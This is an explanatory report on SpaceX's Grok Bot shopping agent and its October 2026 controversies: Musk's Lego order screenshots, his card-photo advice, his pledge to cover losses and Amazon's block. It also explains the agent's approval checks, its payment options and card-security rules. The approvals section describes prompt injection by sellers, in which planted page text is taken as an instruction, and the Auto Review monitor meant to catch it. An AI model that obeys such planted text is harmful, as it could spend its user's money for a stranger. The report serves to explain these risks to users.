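# Elon Musk's promise to cover Grok Bot purchase losses and Amazon's block on the agent, October 2026

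## What is Grok Bot, and how does it act for its users?

Grok Bot is an AI agent from SpaceX, the rocket and technology company that Elon Musk runs. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, for example by operating a web browser, instead of only answering questions. A user sends Grok Bot a message, and the agent then works on a computer in the cloud, where it can sign in to websites, fill in forms and, on request, buy things. In October 2026 Musk promoted its ability to buy things, which led to a public quarrel over who should pay when such an agent makes a mistake and whether a shop has to allow it on its website.

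Over the weekend of 10 and 11 October, Musk advised people to send Grok Bot a photo of their credit card and posted screenshots of a Lego Star Wars order that the agent had placed. By Sunday morning, people online were mocking him because the post appeared to reveal an address, according to Raw Story's *'Just canceled your order'* (2026). A day later, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026) reported that the order came to $241.34 and that Musk denied the address was his home.

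The pledge followed on 15 October UTC, when Musk wrote that SpaceX would make users whole if Grok Bot made a purchase mistake or leaked their card. The post may have been dated 14 October on the US West Coast, because RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), an article on an Argentine technology site, went online at 11:45 UTC, or 4:45 a.m. in California. Within hours users reported that Amazon was blocking the agent's orders. Musk told them to buy elsewhere and suggested that perhaps someone should start a competitor to Amazon. 财联社's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press, reported both replies at 15:44 Beijing time on 16 October, which was 07:44 UTC and 00:44 in California. Musk therefore almost certainly replied on 15 October West Coast time, which could be 15 or 16 October in UTC.

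The company behind Grok Bot has had several names. SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and the resulting unit was called SpaceXAI. On 4 October, Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), and later documents use that name. Users sign in to Grok Bot with an account from Cursor, an AI coding tools company whose business SpaceX has combined with xAI's.

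### How an agent operates a website

An agent carries out a request, such as buying a Lego set, by working through a loop, whereas a chatbot would reply with a list of suggestions. The agent's software takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs one action, such as a click at a point on the screen or a few typed words. The software carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot. A purchase takes many such rounds to search for the product, add it to the basket, enter the delivery address and place the order. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when it reaches a step that only the user can take.

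xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, an undated guide for administrators, classes Grok Bot as a "computer-use agent". The activity log that xAI offers to large customers records the number of screenshots and actions in each session, but not the images or the typed text. Users can open a preview of the agent's screen and watch it click and type, according to the 12 November version of xAI's *Use the computer and apps*.

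Many services offer an API, a structured channel through which one program can make requests of another, and Grok Bot can use an API where it has a connector for it. Otherwise, it works through the screen. xAI's launch-period overview, *Grok Bot*, presents computer use as the way into apps and websites "without a clean API", so the agent can try to shop at a store that has made no arrangement with SpaceX.

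The user gives up some reliability. In the November text, xAI rates a connected app as more reliable than clicking through a website, where each action depends on how the model interpreted the latest picture. If it misreads a size or a quantity early on, the wrong item goes into the basket, even though every later step can go as intended. The model also receives the words on a shop's page through the same channel as all its other input, so the software needs some way to separate the seller's text from the customer's wishes.

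Websites can also interrupt the loop by blocking automated visitors, demanding a new login or showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. By 23 October, xAI's *Frequently asked questions* said that the Bot should pass such steps to users and not get round them, and SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* of 12 November keeps the sentence. The company's documents therefore already covered the possibility that a shop would block the agent.

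### From office assistant to consumer product

SpaceX launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes an internal prototype that caught on across the company. Its examples come from office work, such as a sales Bot that updates customer records from call notes and an operations Bot that processes invoices received in Gmail. The company uses "Bot" to mean one named agent with its own role and memory, and a user can have several. At first, only subscribers to three expensive plans (SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium) could use Grok Bot, on desktop computers and iOS. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* gave the entry price as $120 a month and described the agent as the first product of combining xAI and Cursor.

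Access to Grok Bot widened quickly. On 21 August, xAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) announced its addition to SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the remaining Cursor Teams plans. Some of the jobs on offer already involved spending, as one sample Bot in the announcement builds a website and buys its domain. The ordinary SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans followed on 26 August, according to SpaceXSI's dated list of announcements, and large companies could join from 3 September. On 12 October, a day or two after Musk's Lego post, SpaceX launched The X Subscription, a general consumer plan that bundles Grok Bot with Cursor, the Grok chat app and the paid tier of the social network X. Under the terms of 12 November, however, the cheapest paid tier, Plus, did not include Grok Bot.

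Grok Bot remains a separate product from the Grok chat app, with its own download, and the rules of one do not automatically apply to the other. According to a reply in the Cursor user forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, Cursor's privacy settings apply to Grok Bot, and the general legal pages on xAI's site cover xAI's own products.

Early on, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* pointed out that an agent that signs in to business systems may inherit access to customer records and email, so a firm has to know which identity the agent uses and how to revoke its permissions. Much the same concern applies to personal accounts, since an agent that signs in to someone's account at a shop can see the order history, saved addresses and often a stored payment method.

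### One computer for all of a user's Bots

Grok Bot runs on a persistent computer in Cursor's cloud, and each user gets one, with a browser, a file system and a command line. The agent keeps working when the user closes the laptop or the phone app, which are used only for chat, review and approvals. The cloud computer is a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel and memory. In its guide for administrators, xAI promises hardware-level separation between users' machines.

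A single user's Bots are not walled off from each other in this way. One line of the launch-period overview has each Bot running on a cloud machine, which could suggest separate machines, but a later passage explains that they all use the same one. Cursor's *Grok Bot* states that the computer belongs to the account, not to any individual Bot. *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, an independent walkthrough by Copes, also found one managed Linux machine per user. All of the user's Bots share its files, its browser cookies and signed-in sessions, and the credentials stored for command-line programs. Each Bot has its own screen, so several can click through websites at once, but xAI warned in November that these screens are not a security boundary, and the October wording of its *Use the computer and apps* has the same warning.

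The design saves work because a user signs in to a website once, the session persists, and another Bot can pick up where the first left off. It also makes a login provided for one purpose available for every other. Someone who lets a shopping Bot sign in to a store also gives access to the Bot that sorts their email. Deleting the shopping Bot does not end that access, because the files and browser sessions stay on the computer. The user has to sign out of the store there.

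The agent can also access the user's own Mac or Windows computer, but only under a separate setting. By default, it must ask for permission every time. Refusing permission does not affect what the Bot does in the cloud, where the shopping happens.

Users also don't know which AI model is doing the work. At the launch in August, Constellation Research could find no disclosure of the models in use, and the October version of the FAQ does not cover the subject. According to the 12 November version, users cannot choose the model. For each task, Grok Bot picks the one it rates most likely to produce the best outcome, which can be one of SpaceXSI's own or one from another company on its list of data processors. The choice can differ from one request to the next, and Grok Bot does not show it. SpaceXSI mentions Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's Claude family, as one to which it might route a task.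 Two orders placed by the same person may therefore run on models from rival companies, which makes it hard to judge the agent by the published record of any one model. A customer who receives the wrong item also cannot tell which company's model chose it.

### Approvals and Auto Review

The main protection against unwanted actions is the approval step, where the agent stops and the user allows or denies its proposed action. Auto Review, a model-based check separate from the model that does the work, determines when approval is needed. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, last updated on 23 November 2026, it checks each action before the Bot runs a command, uses a connected app or operates its computer. Most actions pass and run without asking the user. When one does not pass, a card appears in the chat with the proposed operation and its inputs, and the Bot waits.

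The card usually has three buttons. "Allow once" lets the action go ahead without saving a rule. "Always allow" also saves a rule that lets similar actions run automatically in future. "Deny" stops the action, and under the November wording the Bot will neither try it again nor ask about it until the user sends another message. A user who taps "Always allow" for one order may also be approving later orders that Auto Review's model classifies as similar.

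Users can also write two kinds of rules in plain words. An "Ask first" rule always stops a matching action for the user's decision. An "Allow automatically" rule lets a matching action proceed only if Auto Review finds no other reason to stop it. If both match, "Ask first" takes priority. For example, a user who has allowed the agent to buy toys but has also told it to ask before any purchase should see a card for every toy. With the permission alone, a toy order might go through without a card, or Auto Review might still stop it for another reason. In November, a user could keep up to 20 rules of each kind, and once the list of permissions was full, tapping "Always allow" again would replace the oldest one.

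All this depends on Auto Review being on. According to the November page, it is on by default, but a user can turn it off. The Bot then runs actions without checking them first and ignores the user's rules, including "Ask first". Employers on the Enterprise plan can lock the setting. According to xAI's guide, Team Bots, which several colleagues share, run without Auto Review in chats where nobody can answer a card, unless an administrator enforces it.

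Several of these provisions changed in the weeks after Musk's pledge. The version of xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* that was online by 23 October is a better guide than the November text to what users faced at the time of the pledge, and the two differ on points that matter to shoppers.

| Provision | Wording by 23 October 2026 | Wording of 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered card from work that the user did not start in a chat | Expires after about 10 minutes | Expires after 30 minutes |
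| Where the user's own rules apply | On one desktop and the cloud computer linked to it; another desktop needs its own | On the user's account, for every desktop and the mobile app |
| Passwords | The user takes control of the cloud computer and types them | The system can fill them in from stored logins or a secure form, without showing them to the model |
| Payment | The user should take control for payment confirmations | A card that the user has saved goes in at checkout with no separate approval; bank verification stays with the user |

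In both versions, an approval card from a live chat waits for an answer with no time limit, and if a card expires unanswered, the action does not run. The change in the last row, however, weakens the user's control over payments. By November the company was telling customers who want to approve every payment not to save a payment card. Customers who pay through a wallet such as Link are subject to that wallet's own rules.

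The November page also describes a defence against prompt injection, in which someone, such as a seller, plants text in a page or message and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. Auto Review takes account of what the user asked for in their own messages, and does not count text from an email or a web page as a request. Testing is needed to show how well this works. xAI says Auto Review is model-based and should "complement, not replace" tight limits on access and explicit instructions about where to stop. It recommends such instructions for purchases and financial transfers, among other actions.

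Both versions also warn that an approval controls the proposed action and "does not reverse work already completed." Suppose the agent has chosen the wrong Lego set and a card appears at the last step. The user can still refuse, provided the card shows enough to reveal the mistake and the user reads it. But if the user taps "Allow once", or if no card appears because Auto Review matched the toy order to the request for a toy, the order is placed and the approval system cannot cancel it. The user then has to ask the shop for a cancellation or a return, or look for someone else to bear the cost.

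## What did Musk's Lego order reveal?

The best-known Grok Bot purchase is Musk's own. He asked the agent to research which Star Wars Lego sets are the most fun for young children and order them. It ordered five items for $241.34. Musk then posted screenshots of the order on X with the comment "As easy as that." He had 241.7 million followers at the time, according to *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App* (Marquis, 2026), an article on the car site Jalopnik.

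The post is dated 11 October. Its identification number, which encodes the time of posting, puts it at 05:35 UTC, just after midnight in Texas and still Saturday evening in California. Earlier that weekend Musk had advised people to photograph their credit cards for the agent, and one user had told him that Amazon was starting to block Grok. Musk answered that Grok would find another way to buy things and had just ordered Lego directly from Lego's website. *马斯克称给信用卡拍照就能用Grok购物* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, is the source for this exchange. The first complaint about Amazon therefore came about four days before the pledge.

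In June, SpaceX's AI unit launched a shopping assistant called Go with the delivery company Gopuff. According to 快科技, Go works inside Gopuff's app, where it fills a basket from Gopuff's own stock and lets returning customers check out with one tap. The Lego order was a harder test because the agent had to order through a shop's public website. The request, as Musk described it, named no particular set and no price limit, so the agent also had a good deal of freedom.

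### What the screenshots showed

The fullest account of the images is גינזבורג (2026), in *מאסק ביקש מגרוק להזמין לו לגו, וחשף את פרטיו האישיים*, an article by Daniella Ginzburg for the Israeli news site ynet. Anyone who opened Musk's post could read:

- a shipping address and a separate billing address, both in Texas
- an email address
- the order number
- the type of card and its last four digits

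The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES* has the same list, but it refers to another outlet's report, so it may not be independent confirmation. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Shows Off Grok's Online Shopping Skills* (2026) provides better support, mentioning the email address, the Texas addresses, the order number and partial card details. None of these lists includes the full card number, the expiry date or the security code.

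Press reports disagree on whether the addresses were blurred. *Elon Musk be akarta mutatni, milyen menő a Grok*, an article on the Hungarian computer site PCWPlus, describes them as blurred but still perfectly legible. IBTimes UK wrote of "unredacted purchase information", and no other outlet mentions blurring. PCWPlus may have seen a copy that somebody else had edited. It is also the only outlet to report that the post was still online on 13 October. Deleting it by then would have achieved little, since others had already copied and shared the image.

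International Cyber Digest, an X account that covers computer security, shared the screenshot less than four hours after Musk posted it. It rated his "OPSEC level" (operational security, or keeping useful details from adversaries) as "broadcasting my home address and order details to 242 million followers." Musk replied that the address receives his mail and is not where he lives. In another reply, which Raw Story quotes, he said that his security team collects mail there and that the address had "already been doxxed multiple times." Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, usually their home address.

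Aaron Fritschner, chief of staff to the Democratic congressman Don Beyer, recalled that Musk had once banned journalists from the platform for discussing an account that tracked his jet, and had called that doxxing. Musk defended his own post by saying the address was already public. One could have defended the jet tracker in much the same way, because it used publicly available flight data.

Musk's answer is reasonable about the address. If strangers already knew it and he sleeps somewhere else, publishing it again adds little. But the replies quoted in the press don't cover the email address, the order number or the card digits, and he did not claim that any of these were already public.

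### Who exposed the data?

Musk made the order details public himself. Grok Bot reported the finished order to him, as it should have, and he posted a screenshot of the report. The Yeshiva World says explicitly that the details came out through Musk's screenshot and not through any reported breach of Grok. No other outlet describes the agent sending the data to anyone it should not have. Someone who bought the same sets by hand and posted the confirmation page would have exposed the same details.

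The episode is therefore poor evidence about how safely Grok Bot handles a card, although the headlines made it look like a product failure. It does show how easily order details can become public. According to Raw Story, the screenshots showed both the bot's confirmation of the order and Lego's order-confirmation page. A customer who wants to show off the agent has to share some picture of its work, and a picture of a finished purchase will normally contain the customer's details unless someone crops them out. Musk's pledge four days later would not obviously help such a customer, since it refers to Grok Bot leaking the card.

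The screenshots are also weak evidence of what the agent can do on its own. Ginzburg and The Yeshiva World both note that the image doesn't show whether the agent completed the whole transaction or Musk had to approve the payment. The same confirmation page would have appeared whether Auto Review let the order through, Musk tapped "Allow once" on an approval card, or he confirmed the payment himself, as xAI advised at the time.

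PCWPlus is more definite, calling the purchase fully automated and reporting that Musk photographed both sides of his card before the agent placed the order. It gives no source for either detail, and the one about the photographs may combine the Lego post with the advice Musk gave that weekend. It is unknown how the card details reached Lego's checkout. The length of the session and the number of attempts are also unknown, and both would be needed to judge how well the agent shops. The post does establish that Grok Bot got an order through Lego's site, with or without help at the last step.

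### What the details are worth to a stranger

Nobody can pay with only the last four digits of a card number. Most card numbers have 16 digits, and the first identifies the network. Someone who knows that digit and the last four still has eleven to find, which leaves 100 billion combinations. The final digit is a checksum calculated from the others, which cuts the total to 10 billion. Knowing the issuing bank narrows the search much further, because the first six or eight digits identify the issuer. A thief would usually need the expiry date and security code as well. Shops and lawmakers have long treated the last few digits as harmless, and the US Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 allows shops to print up to the last five on a receipt.

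Some companies have used those same digits to verify callers. When a customer phones about a forgotten password, support staff ask for facts the real customer should know, such as the billing address and the last digits of the card number. An impostor who has read them off a screenshot can also answer. If the company then resets the password or changes the email address on the account, the impostor has taken over the account without needing the full card number.

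Order details also make phishing more convincing. A phishing message imitates a trusted sender to obtain a password, a payment or a full card number. Most are vague because the sender knows nothing about the recipient. But if a message about a delayed Lego delivery quotes the correct order number, the exact total and the last four digits of the card, the recipient may well take these details as proof that the shop wrote it. A Bot that sorts its user's email would receive the same message and might be fooled too.

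An order number can be useful to a stranger even without the other order details. The YouTuber Enderman wrote to Musk that he had "just canceled your order" and posted screenshots of a chat with Lego's AI customer service assistant. Raw Story reports that he appeared to use Musk's order number in the chat to request a cancellation. It is not established whether Lego cancelled anything, and Enderman may have been joking. The screenshot of the order also showed the customer's email address, which he could have given if the assistant had asked for it as a second check.

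The addresses also create a physical risk. גינזבורג mentions that people could flood them with unwanted letters and parcels, and that suspicious deliveries could endanger whoever handles the mail. She found no sign of a concrete threat. Unlike most people who share a receipt, Musk has a security team to open his mail, but he also has an audience of 240 million and more enemies than most.

Some of these exposures last longer than others. A bank can replace a card within days, and an order number loses most of its use once the parcel has arrived and the return period has ended. People keep an email address for many years, and changing a home address means moving, which is expensive.

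### The Honan case, and what changed after it

The best-documented takeover of this kind happened to Mat Honan, a writer at the magazine *Wired*, who lost control of his Apple, Google and Twitter accounts in about an hour on 3 August 2012. One of the attackers, who wanted Honan's three-letter Twitter username, helped him reconstruct the attack in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (2012).

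The attackers found Honan's Gmail address on his personal website. Google's password-recovery page then showed them a partly hidden backup address, from which they learned that he had an Apple account. His billing address was in the public registration record of his web domain. They lacked only the last four digits of his card, which they needed because Apple's telephone support would at that time issue a temporary password to a caller who could give both the billing address and those digits.

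The attackers got the last four digits of Honan's existing card from Amazon in two calls. In the first, the caller gave Honan's name, email address and billing address and asked to add a new card to his account. In the second, the caller claimed to have lost access, gave the new card's number as proof of identity, and persuaded Amazon to add a new email address. The attackers used that address to reset the password and log in to the account, which displayed the digits they needed. Apple accepted them. From the Apple account, the attackers reset his Google password, got into his Twitter account, and remotely erased his phone, tablet and laptop.

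Musk's screenshots showed an email address, a billing address and the last four digits of a card, the same kinds of details that Honan's attackers had to collect from several places. The same attack would not necessarily have worked on Musk in 2026. Nothing shows that the email address belonged to an Apple account, and Apple and Amazon closed this route long ago.

Within days of Honan's article, Amazon stopped letting callers change the cards or email addresses on an account, and Apple suspended password resets by phone. In March 2013 Apple introduced two-step verification, which asks for a code from a trusted device in addition to the password. Its later recovery process makes locked-out customers wait, sometimes for several days, and support staff cannot shorten the wait. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the federal government's technical standards,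 stated that answers to questions about personal facts are not an acceptable secret for digital authentication.

However, those guidelines are written for federal agencies. Private companies largely decide what a caller must know, so requirements vary. Some may still accept the last four digits and a billing address, and customers seldom learn which ones do until someone has impersonated them on a call.

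## What happens to a card when its photo is sent to Grok Bot?

On 10 October, before he posted the Lego order, Musk told his followers that to shop with Grok they could "just take a picture of your credit card" and upload it to the chat. Grok would then find the best deal online and order the product, as Ginzburg reported on ynet. The post drew privacy warnings and jokes, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Gives Financial Advice To 'Take a Picture of Your Credit Card'* (2026). In *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers to Let Grok Control Their Credit Cards*, Landymore (2026) treated the Lego purchase as Musk's attempt to lead by example. One user reportedly booked a flight with a card photo, but it is unclear who that was or whether the agent completed the payment without help.

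The advice is less strange than the jokes suggest, since people already read card numbers to restaurants over the phone and type them into the websites of unfamiliar shops. Sending a photo to an agent is riskier mainly because it leaves more copies and each copy can include the security code.

### From the phone to the checkout

A photo of a card can show the number, name, expiry date and security code, which is everything an online shop asks for except the billing address. Visa and Mastercard usually put the code on the back, but American Express prints a four-digit code on the front. Musk paid for his Lego with an American Express card, so a single photo of the front could have been enough for that order. His screenshots showed only the last four digits of the card number, so a thief would have to guess the rest, but a card photo can show all the card details.

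The first copy stays on the phone, which may also back it up to an online photo library. The second is in the conversation with the Bot. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* lists images among the things a user can paste into a message. SpaceXSI syncs conversations across all the devices where the user is signed in, so someone who picks up a signed-in family tablet could scroll back to the photo of the card.

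Grok Bot's software then has to pass the picture to an AI model that can read images. The model turns the picture into numbers that represent its contents and writes out the card's digits as text. If it misreads one digit of the card number, the shop's form will normally reject the number, because the last digit is a checksum that no longer matches the rest. The expiry date and security code have no such checksum, so a mistake there would go unnoticed until the bank declined the payment.

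The model that receives the photo may belong to another company, and the user cannot find out which one. According to SpaceXSI, an employer's list of approved models in Cursor doesn't apply to Grok Bot. An outside provider's agreement with Cursor would determine how long the provider may keep the image, and the cardholder is not a party to that agreement.

At checkout, the agent types the card number into the shop's form. The model can receive the number in the original photo, again in the record of its own instruction to type the digits, and in a screenshot of the completed form. The shop or its payment processor also receives it, as with any online order. If the agent agrees to save the card in the customer's shop account, another Bot on the same cloud computer might later be able to buy there without the photo.

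Stripe, a payments company, warns developers about such leftover copies in *Enable agents to spend*, its guide to giving agents temporary card numbers. It advises developers who host an agent to write the card details to a protected file, because details in a program's ordinary output can end up in transcripts and logs. A permanent card number needs even more care than a temporary one because it usually works for years.

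A Bot can also store stable preferences and summaries of earlier work in its memory. SpaceXSI does not say whether a card number could be stored there. It suggests that users ask a Bot what it remembers about them, but the answer comes from a model and would not prove that the servers hold no other copy of the number.

### Which privacy policy applies?

To find out what happens to a card photo, Ginzburg checked xAI's privacy policy, which allows the company to keep what users upload, including images, and use it to improve the service and train models. Deleted conversations should disappear from the company's systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. She also noted that xAI warns users against giving Grok sensitive personal information.

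xAI's privacy policy covers the Grok chat app, but Grok Bot runs on a Cursor account. In its October instructions, xAI referred users to Cursor's privacy policy for the contractual details, which fits the reply in Cursor's user forum. Cursor's policy therefore governed photos sent in the Grok Bot app. Musk made the two apps easy to confuse by writing of "Grok" and "the chat" without naming the app. A follower who uploaded a card to the Grok chat app instead would have sent it under xAI's policy.

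The two sets of rules differ most on deletion. SpaceXSI also gives a 30-day period for Grok Bot, but it starts when the user deletes the entire Cursor account, which a programmer may also use to write code. This is the only fixed deadline in SpaceXSI's FAQ. Deleting one Bot removes its conversation from the app, but how long the data stays on the servers depends on Cursor's terms. A user who had read about xAI's policy in the press might delete the chat and expect the photo to be gone in a month.

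Users can opt out of training in their Cursor settings, but an earlier opt-out in the Grok chat app may not carry over. Opting out does not prevent storage. xAI says Grok Bot requires data storage and does not support Legacy Privacy Mode, an older Cursor setting for customers who do not want their code stored.

Storage is probably the more serious risk. A model is unlikely to memorise a card number that appeared once in its training data, but anyone who gains access to a stored photo can read the card.

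In July, Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, had been sending entire code repositories to a Google Cloud storage area that the company controlled. A security researcher discovered the uploads, and SpaceXAI said it would delete the data. Deletion does not undo an exposure, so developers whose code contained passwords or access keys might still have to replace them. Grok Build is a different product, and the incident is not evidence that Grok Bot collects more than it needs. But as with an access key, if a stranger may have copied a card number, only replacing it makes the old one useless.

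### The company's own advice

In October, xAI neither recommended card photos nor warned against them. It told users not to send passwords or one-time codes in ordinary chat and to take control of the cloud computer for "payment confirmations". It did not explain whether the phrase covered only a bank's request for a verification code or also the final click on the payment button. Users who took the broader meaning could take over at the checkout and type the card number themselves, instead of putting it in the chat from the start as in Musk's method.

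By 23 November, xAI had given that part of its instructions the heading "Keep passwords and payment details out of the chat". The heading contradicts Musk's advice, but the text below it still lists only passwords, one-time codes and API keys (passwords for programs) as things not to send. It is unknown whether the criticism of Musk's post prompted the change.

The company had also added Vault, which stores logins and payment cards, and Secure Form, which lets users enter such details outside the conversation. The security instructions online by 23 October mention a form for addresses and phone numbers but no place to save a card. The documents of 12 November describe Vault. It was therefore probably added between those dates, so anyone who followed Musk's advice when he gave it would not have had it.

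The documents disagree on whether Vault hides the card from the model. xAI writes in its instructions on using the computer that the system fills in values from Vault without the Bot seeing them. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* says the same and explicitly includes cards. But according to xAI's security instructions of 23 November, a Bot in the Grok Bot app can see the number and security code of a saved card so that it can type them at checkout. It is safer to assume that the model sees the card, because the security instructions are more specific and xAI has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

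Vault would then offer less protection than people who work in payments would expect from its name. Stripe's *What is a payment vault?* describes a separate system that encrypts the card number and gives the business a substitute value, called a token, for later payments, so the card number never reaches the business's servers. Grok Bot's Vault would keep the number out of the user's messages but still give it to the model at checkout.

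A Secure Form looks like the better choice for people who want to use their own card. xAI writes that values from these forms go into the web page without being shown to the model. The form has an option to save the card in Vault, and users who leave it unticked also keep control over each later payment.

### How Link pays without revealing the card

A safer method already existed when Musk gave his advice. Grok Bot had supported Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, since 28 August, six weeks earlier. Stripe has confirmed that Link helps power the agent's payments, and Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* lists Grok Bot among the agents that can use it. Link stores the customer's card or bank account details. The agent receives only a means of paying for one purchase, as Hill explained in *Giving agents the ability to pay* when Stripe launched the wallet for agents.

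When the agent reaches a checkout, it works out how the shop accepts payment. It then sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and a description of at least 100 characters. The customer reads the request on Link's website or in its app and approves or refuses it, while the agent keeps checking for an answer. Stripe gives the customer 30 minutes to respond, although the limit is 10 in an older Link FAQ. If the request expires, the agent cannot make the purchase.

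After approval, Link issues one of three things:

- For an ordinary card form, it creates a single-use card with its own number, expiry date and security code. The agent types these into the form. In Stripe's sample request, the card expires 12 hours after the agent asked for it.
- On supported checkout pages that run on Stripe, it can issue a payment token instead. The agent puts the token into a field that human shoppers do not see, and the page fills in the payment and address details. The token lasts for up to 30 minutes.
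- A seller that takes payments directly from software can accept a third type, called a shared payment token, without any checkout page.

Purchases at many shops would need the single-use card. In its announcement about Muse, a personal agent from Meta, Stripe said that more than one million businesses accept Link directly and that single-use cards are used for the rest.

A shop can't charge more than the approved amount. If it tries, Stripe requires a new request for the correct sum. An agent that learns of a delivery fee late can ask to raise the amount on an approved request, but the customer has to approve the new total. If the bank wants to verify the cardholder, Link sends the customer to complete the check and then resumes the payment. The wallet can also have spending limits per purchase, per day and per 30 days, though Stripe allows any of them to be unlimited.

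The restriction to one merchant is harder to assess. Hill wrote that Stripe can restrict a payment credential by amount, currency and merchant. For a single-use card, however, the agent supplies the merchant's name and web address. If a fake shop has fooled the agent, the customer may recognize the name on the approval screen and see no reason to refuse. With the two kinds of token, Link itself identifies the seller. Stripe's developer guide explains in detail what happens when a charge exceeds the approved amount, but it has no equivalent explanation for a charge from the wrong seller.

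Customers can also give up some of this protection. At launch, Link required a person to review every request, but it now lets customers approve a budget and leave the individual purchases to the agent. Link still creates a new card number for each purchase, so a stolen number is of little use. However, someone who tricks the agent could make it spend whatever is left of the budget.

Link is available to customers in the United States and Canada, though they can buy from shops elsewhere. Musk's audience is worldwide, and for a follower in Tel Aviv or Buenos Aires, sending a photo of the card may have been more practical at the time.

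It is also unclear how Grok Bot handles a card photo when Link is available. Link tells customers to choose it as the payment option when they ask the agent to buy something, which suggests that Grok Bot may not use it automatically. Neither version of xAI's security instructions mentions photographed cards, so it is unclear whether Grok Bot refuses such a photo, suggests Link or types in the details, and whether it deletes the image after the purchase. By November there were more ways to pay, including the wallets X Money and Shop Pay. xAI's instructions on using the computer specify which source a Bot tries first for a login, but they list the payment options without ranking them.

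### The rule against keeping security codes

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, restricts how businesses store some of the data in a card photo. It generally forbids them to keep the card's security code, even in encrypted form, once the bank has authorised the payment. A business may store the card number if it has a reason to and makes the stored number unreadable, for example by encrypting it.

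The rule protects customers because many online shops ask for the code as a sign that the buyer has the card. If shops kept the codes, a thief who stole one shop's database could use the cards at other shops. A card photo defeats this precaution by keeping the number and the code together. Because the code is part of the image, the company would have to delete the photo or black out the code, and also remove the digits from any transcript or screenshot.

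But PCI DSS may not bind a company that holds a card photo for a customer. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks impose this industry standard through contracts. Banks pass the obligations on to sellers that accept cards, and sellers pass them on to the firms that handle card data for them. SpaceX must follow the standard when it charges cards for its own subscriptions, because it is the seller. When Grok Bot orders from Lego, however, Lego is the seller and the agent acts for the buyer.

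SpaceX could argue that it is only helping cardholders store their own information. Cardholders are allowed to write down their number and code, and some password managers store both. But the standard covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data, and a company that takes in cards so that its software can pay with them seems to fit that description. Many password managers also differ from Grok Bot because they encrypt the data so that the company itself cannot read it, while a model must read a card photo before Grok Bot can use it.

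State law does not settle the matter. Minnesota bars businesses that accept cards from keeping the security code after authorisation, and Nevada requires such businesses to comply with PCI DSS. Both laws focus on the business that accepts the card, so SpaceX could make the same argument that this business is Lego.

Vault raises the problem more directly than a forgotten photo does. xAI wrote in November that a Bot can see a saved card's security code at each new checkout. If so, the system must keep the code between purchases, and an ordinary shop that did this would break PCI DSS. SpaceX would have to argue that it holds the code for the cardholder. xAI's security instructions do not mention PCI DSS.

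### A $400 flight by each route

Suppose a user whose card has a $10,000 limit and no balance asks Grok Bot to book a $400 flight. In the first case, the user attaches a photo of the card. The agent finds the flight, fills in the passenger's details and types the card number, expiry date and security code into the airline's form. The bank authorises $400, which leaves $9,600 of credit on a card whose details are still in the chat.

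In the second case, the user has connected Link. The agent finds the same flight and sends a request for $400 that names the airline. The user approves it on a phone, and the agent types in a single-use card number. If the airline adds $30 for a suitcase on the last page, the agent has to ask the user to approve the new total of $430.

| | Card photo | Single-use card from Link |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the permanent card number, apart from the bank | Cursor, the company whose model reads the photo, and the airline or its payment processor | Stripe |
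| What a thief could spend with the leaked details | Up to $9,600, at any shop that accepts them | Up to $400 before the airline charges the card, and nothing afterwards |
| How the user stops it | Freezes the card and asks the bank for a new one | Cancels the request if the agent has not used it yet, and keeps the permanent card |

The $9,600 is an upper limit, and most thieves would get less. The bank's fraud checks may block an unusual purchase, and some shops ask the cardholder to confirm a payment with a code or in the bank's app. European rules require this confirmation for many online payments, but American shops often don't ask for it. The user may also get stolen money back. But deleting the chat would not stop the thief, so the user would need a new card number and would have to update every subscription that charges the old one.

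A single-use card can cause small problems. If the user later changes the flight and owes a fee, the airline cannot charge the old number again, so the agent has to make a new request. The same problem may occur on the day of booking if the airline charges separately for the ticket and the suitcase.

Neither method ensures that the agent books the right flight. Suppose the user wants to fly to San José, Costa Rica, and the agent picks San Jose, California, at the same price and with the same airline. Link's approval screen gives the user one more chance to notice the mistake, provided that the agent's description names the destination clearly. If the user misses it, the single-use card will pay for the wrong ticket, as the photographed card would.

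## How often do shopping agents make mistakes or leak data?

Jornal 24 Horas' *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026), an article on a Brazilian news site, embeds the English post of Musk's pledge, which has "never happened yet" in brackets after the mention of a leaked card. The brackets may refer only to leaks or also to purchase mistakes, which come earlier in the same sentence. It is plausible that Grok Bot had never leaked a card, but much harder to believe that it had never bought the wrong thing.

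Musk did not say how many purchases the agent had made. Grok Bot had been on sale for 65 days, and his advice to send it card photos was five days old. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent attempts, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A thousand purchases without a leak would still be compatible with a rate of one leak in every 333 purchases. After 100,000 purchases without a leak, the limit would fall to about one in 33,000.

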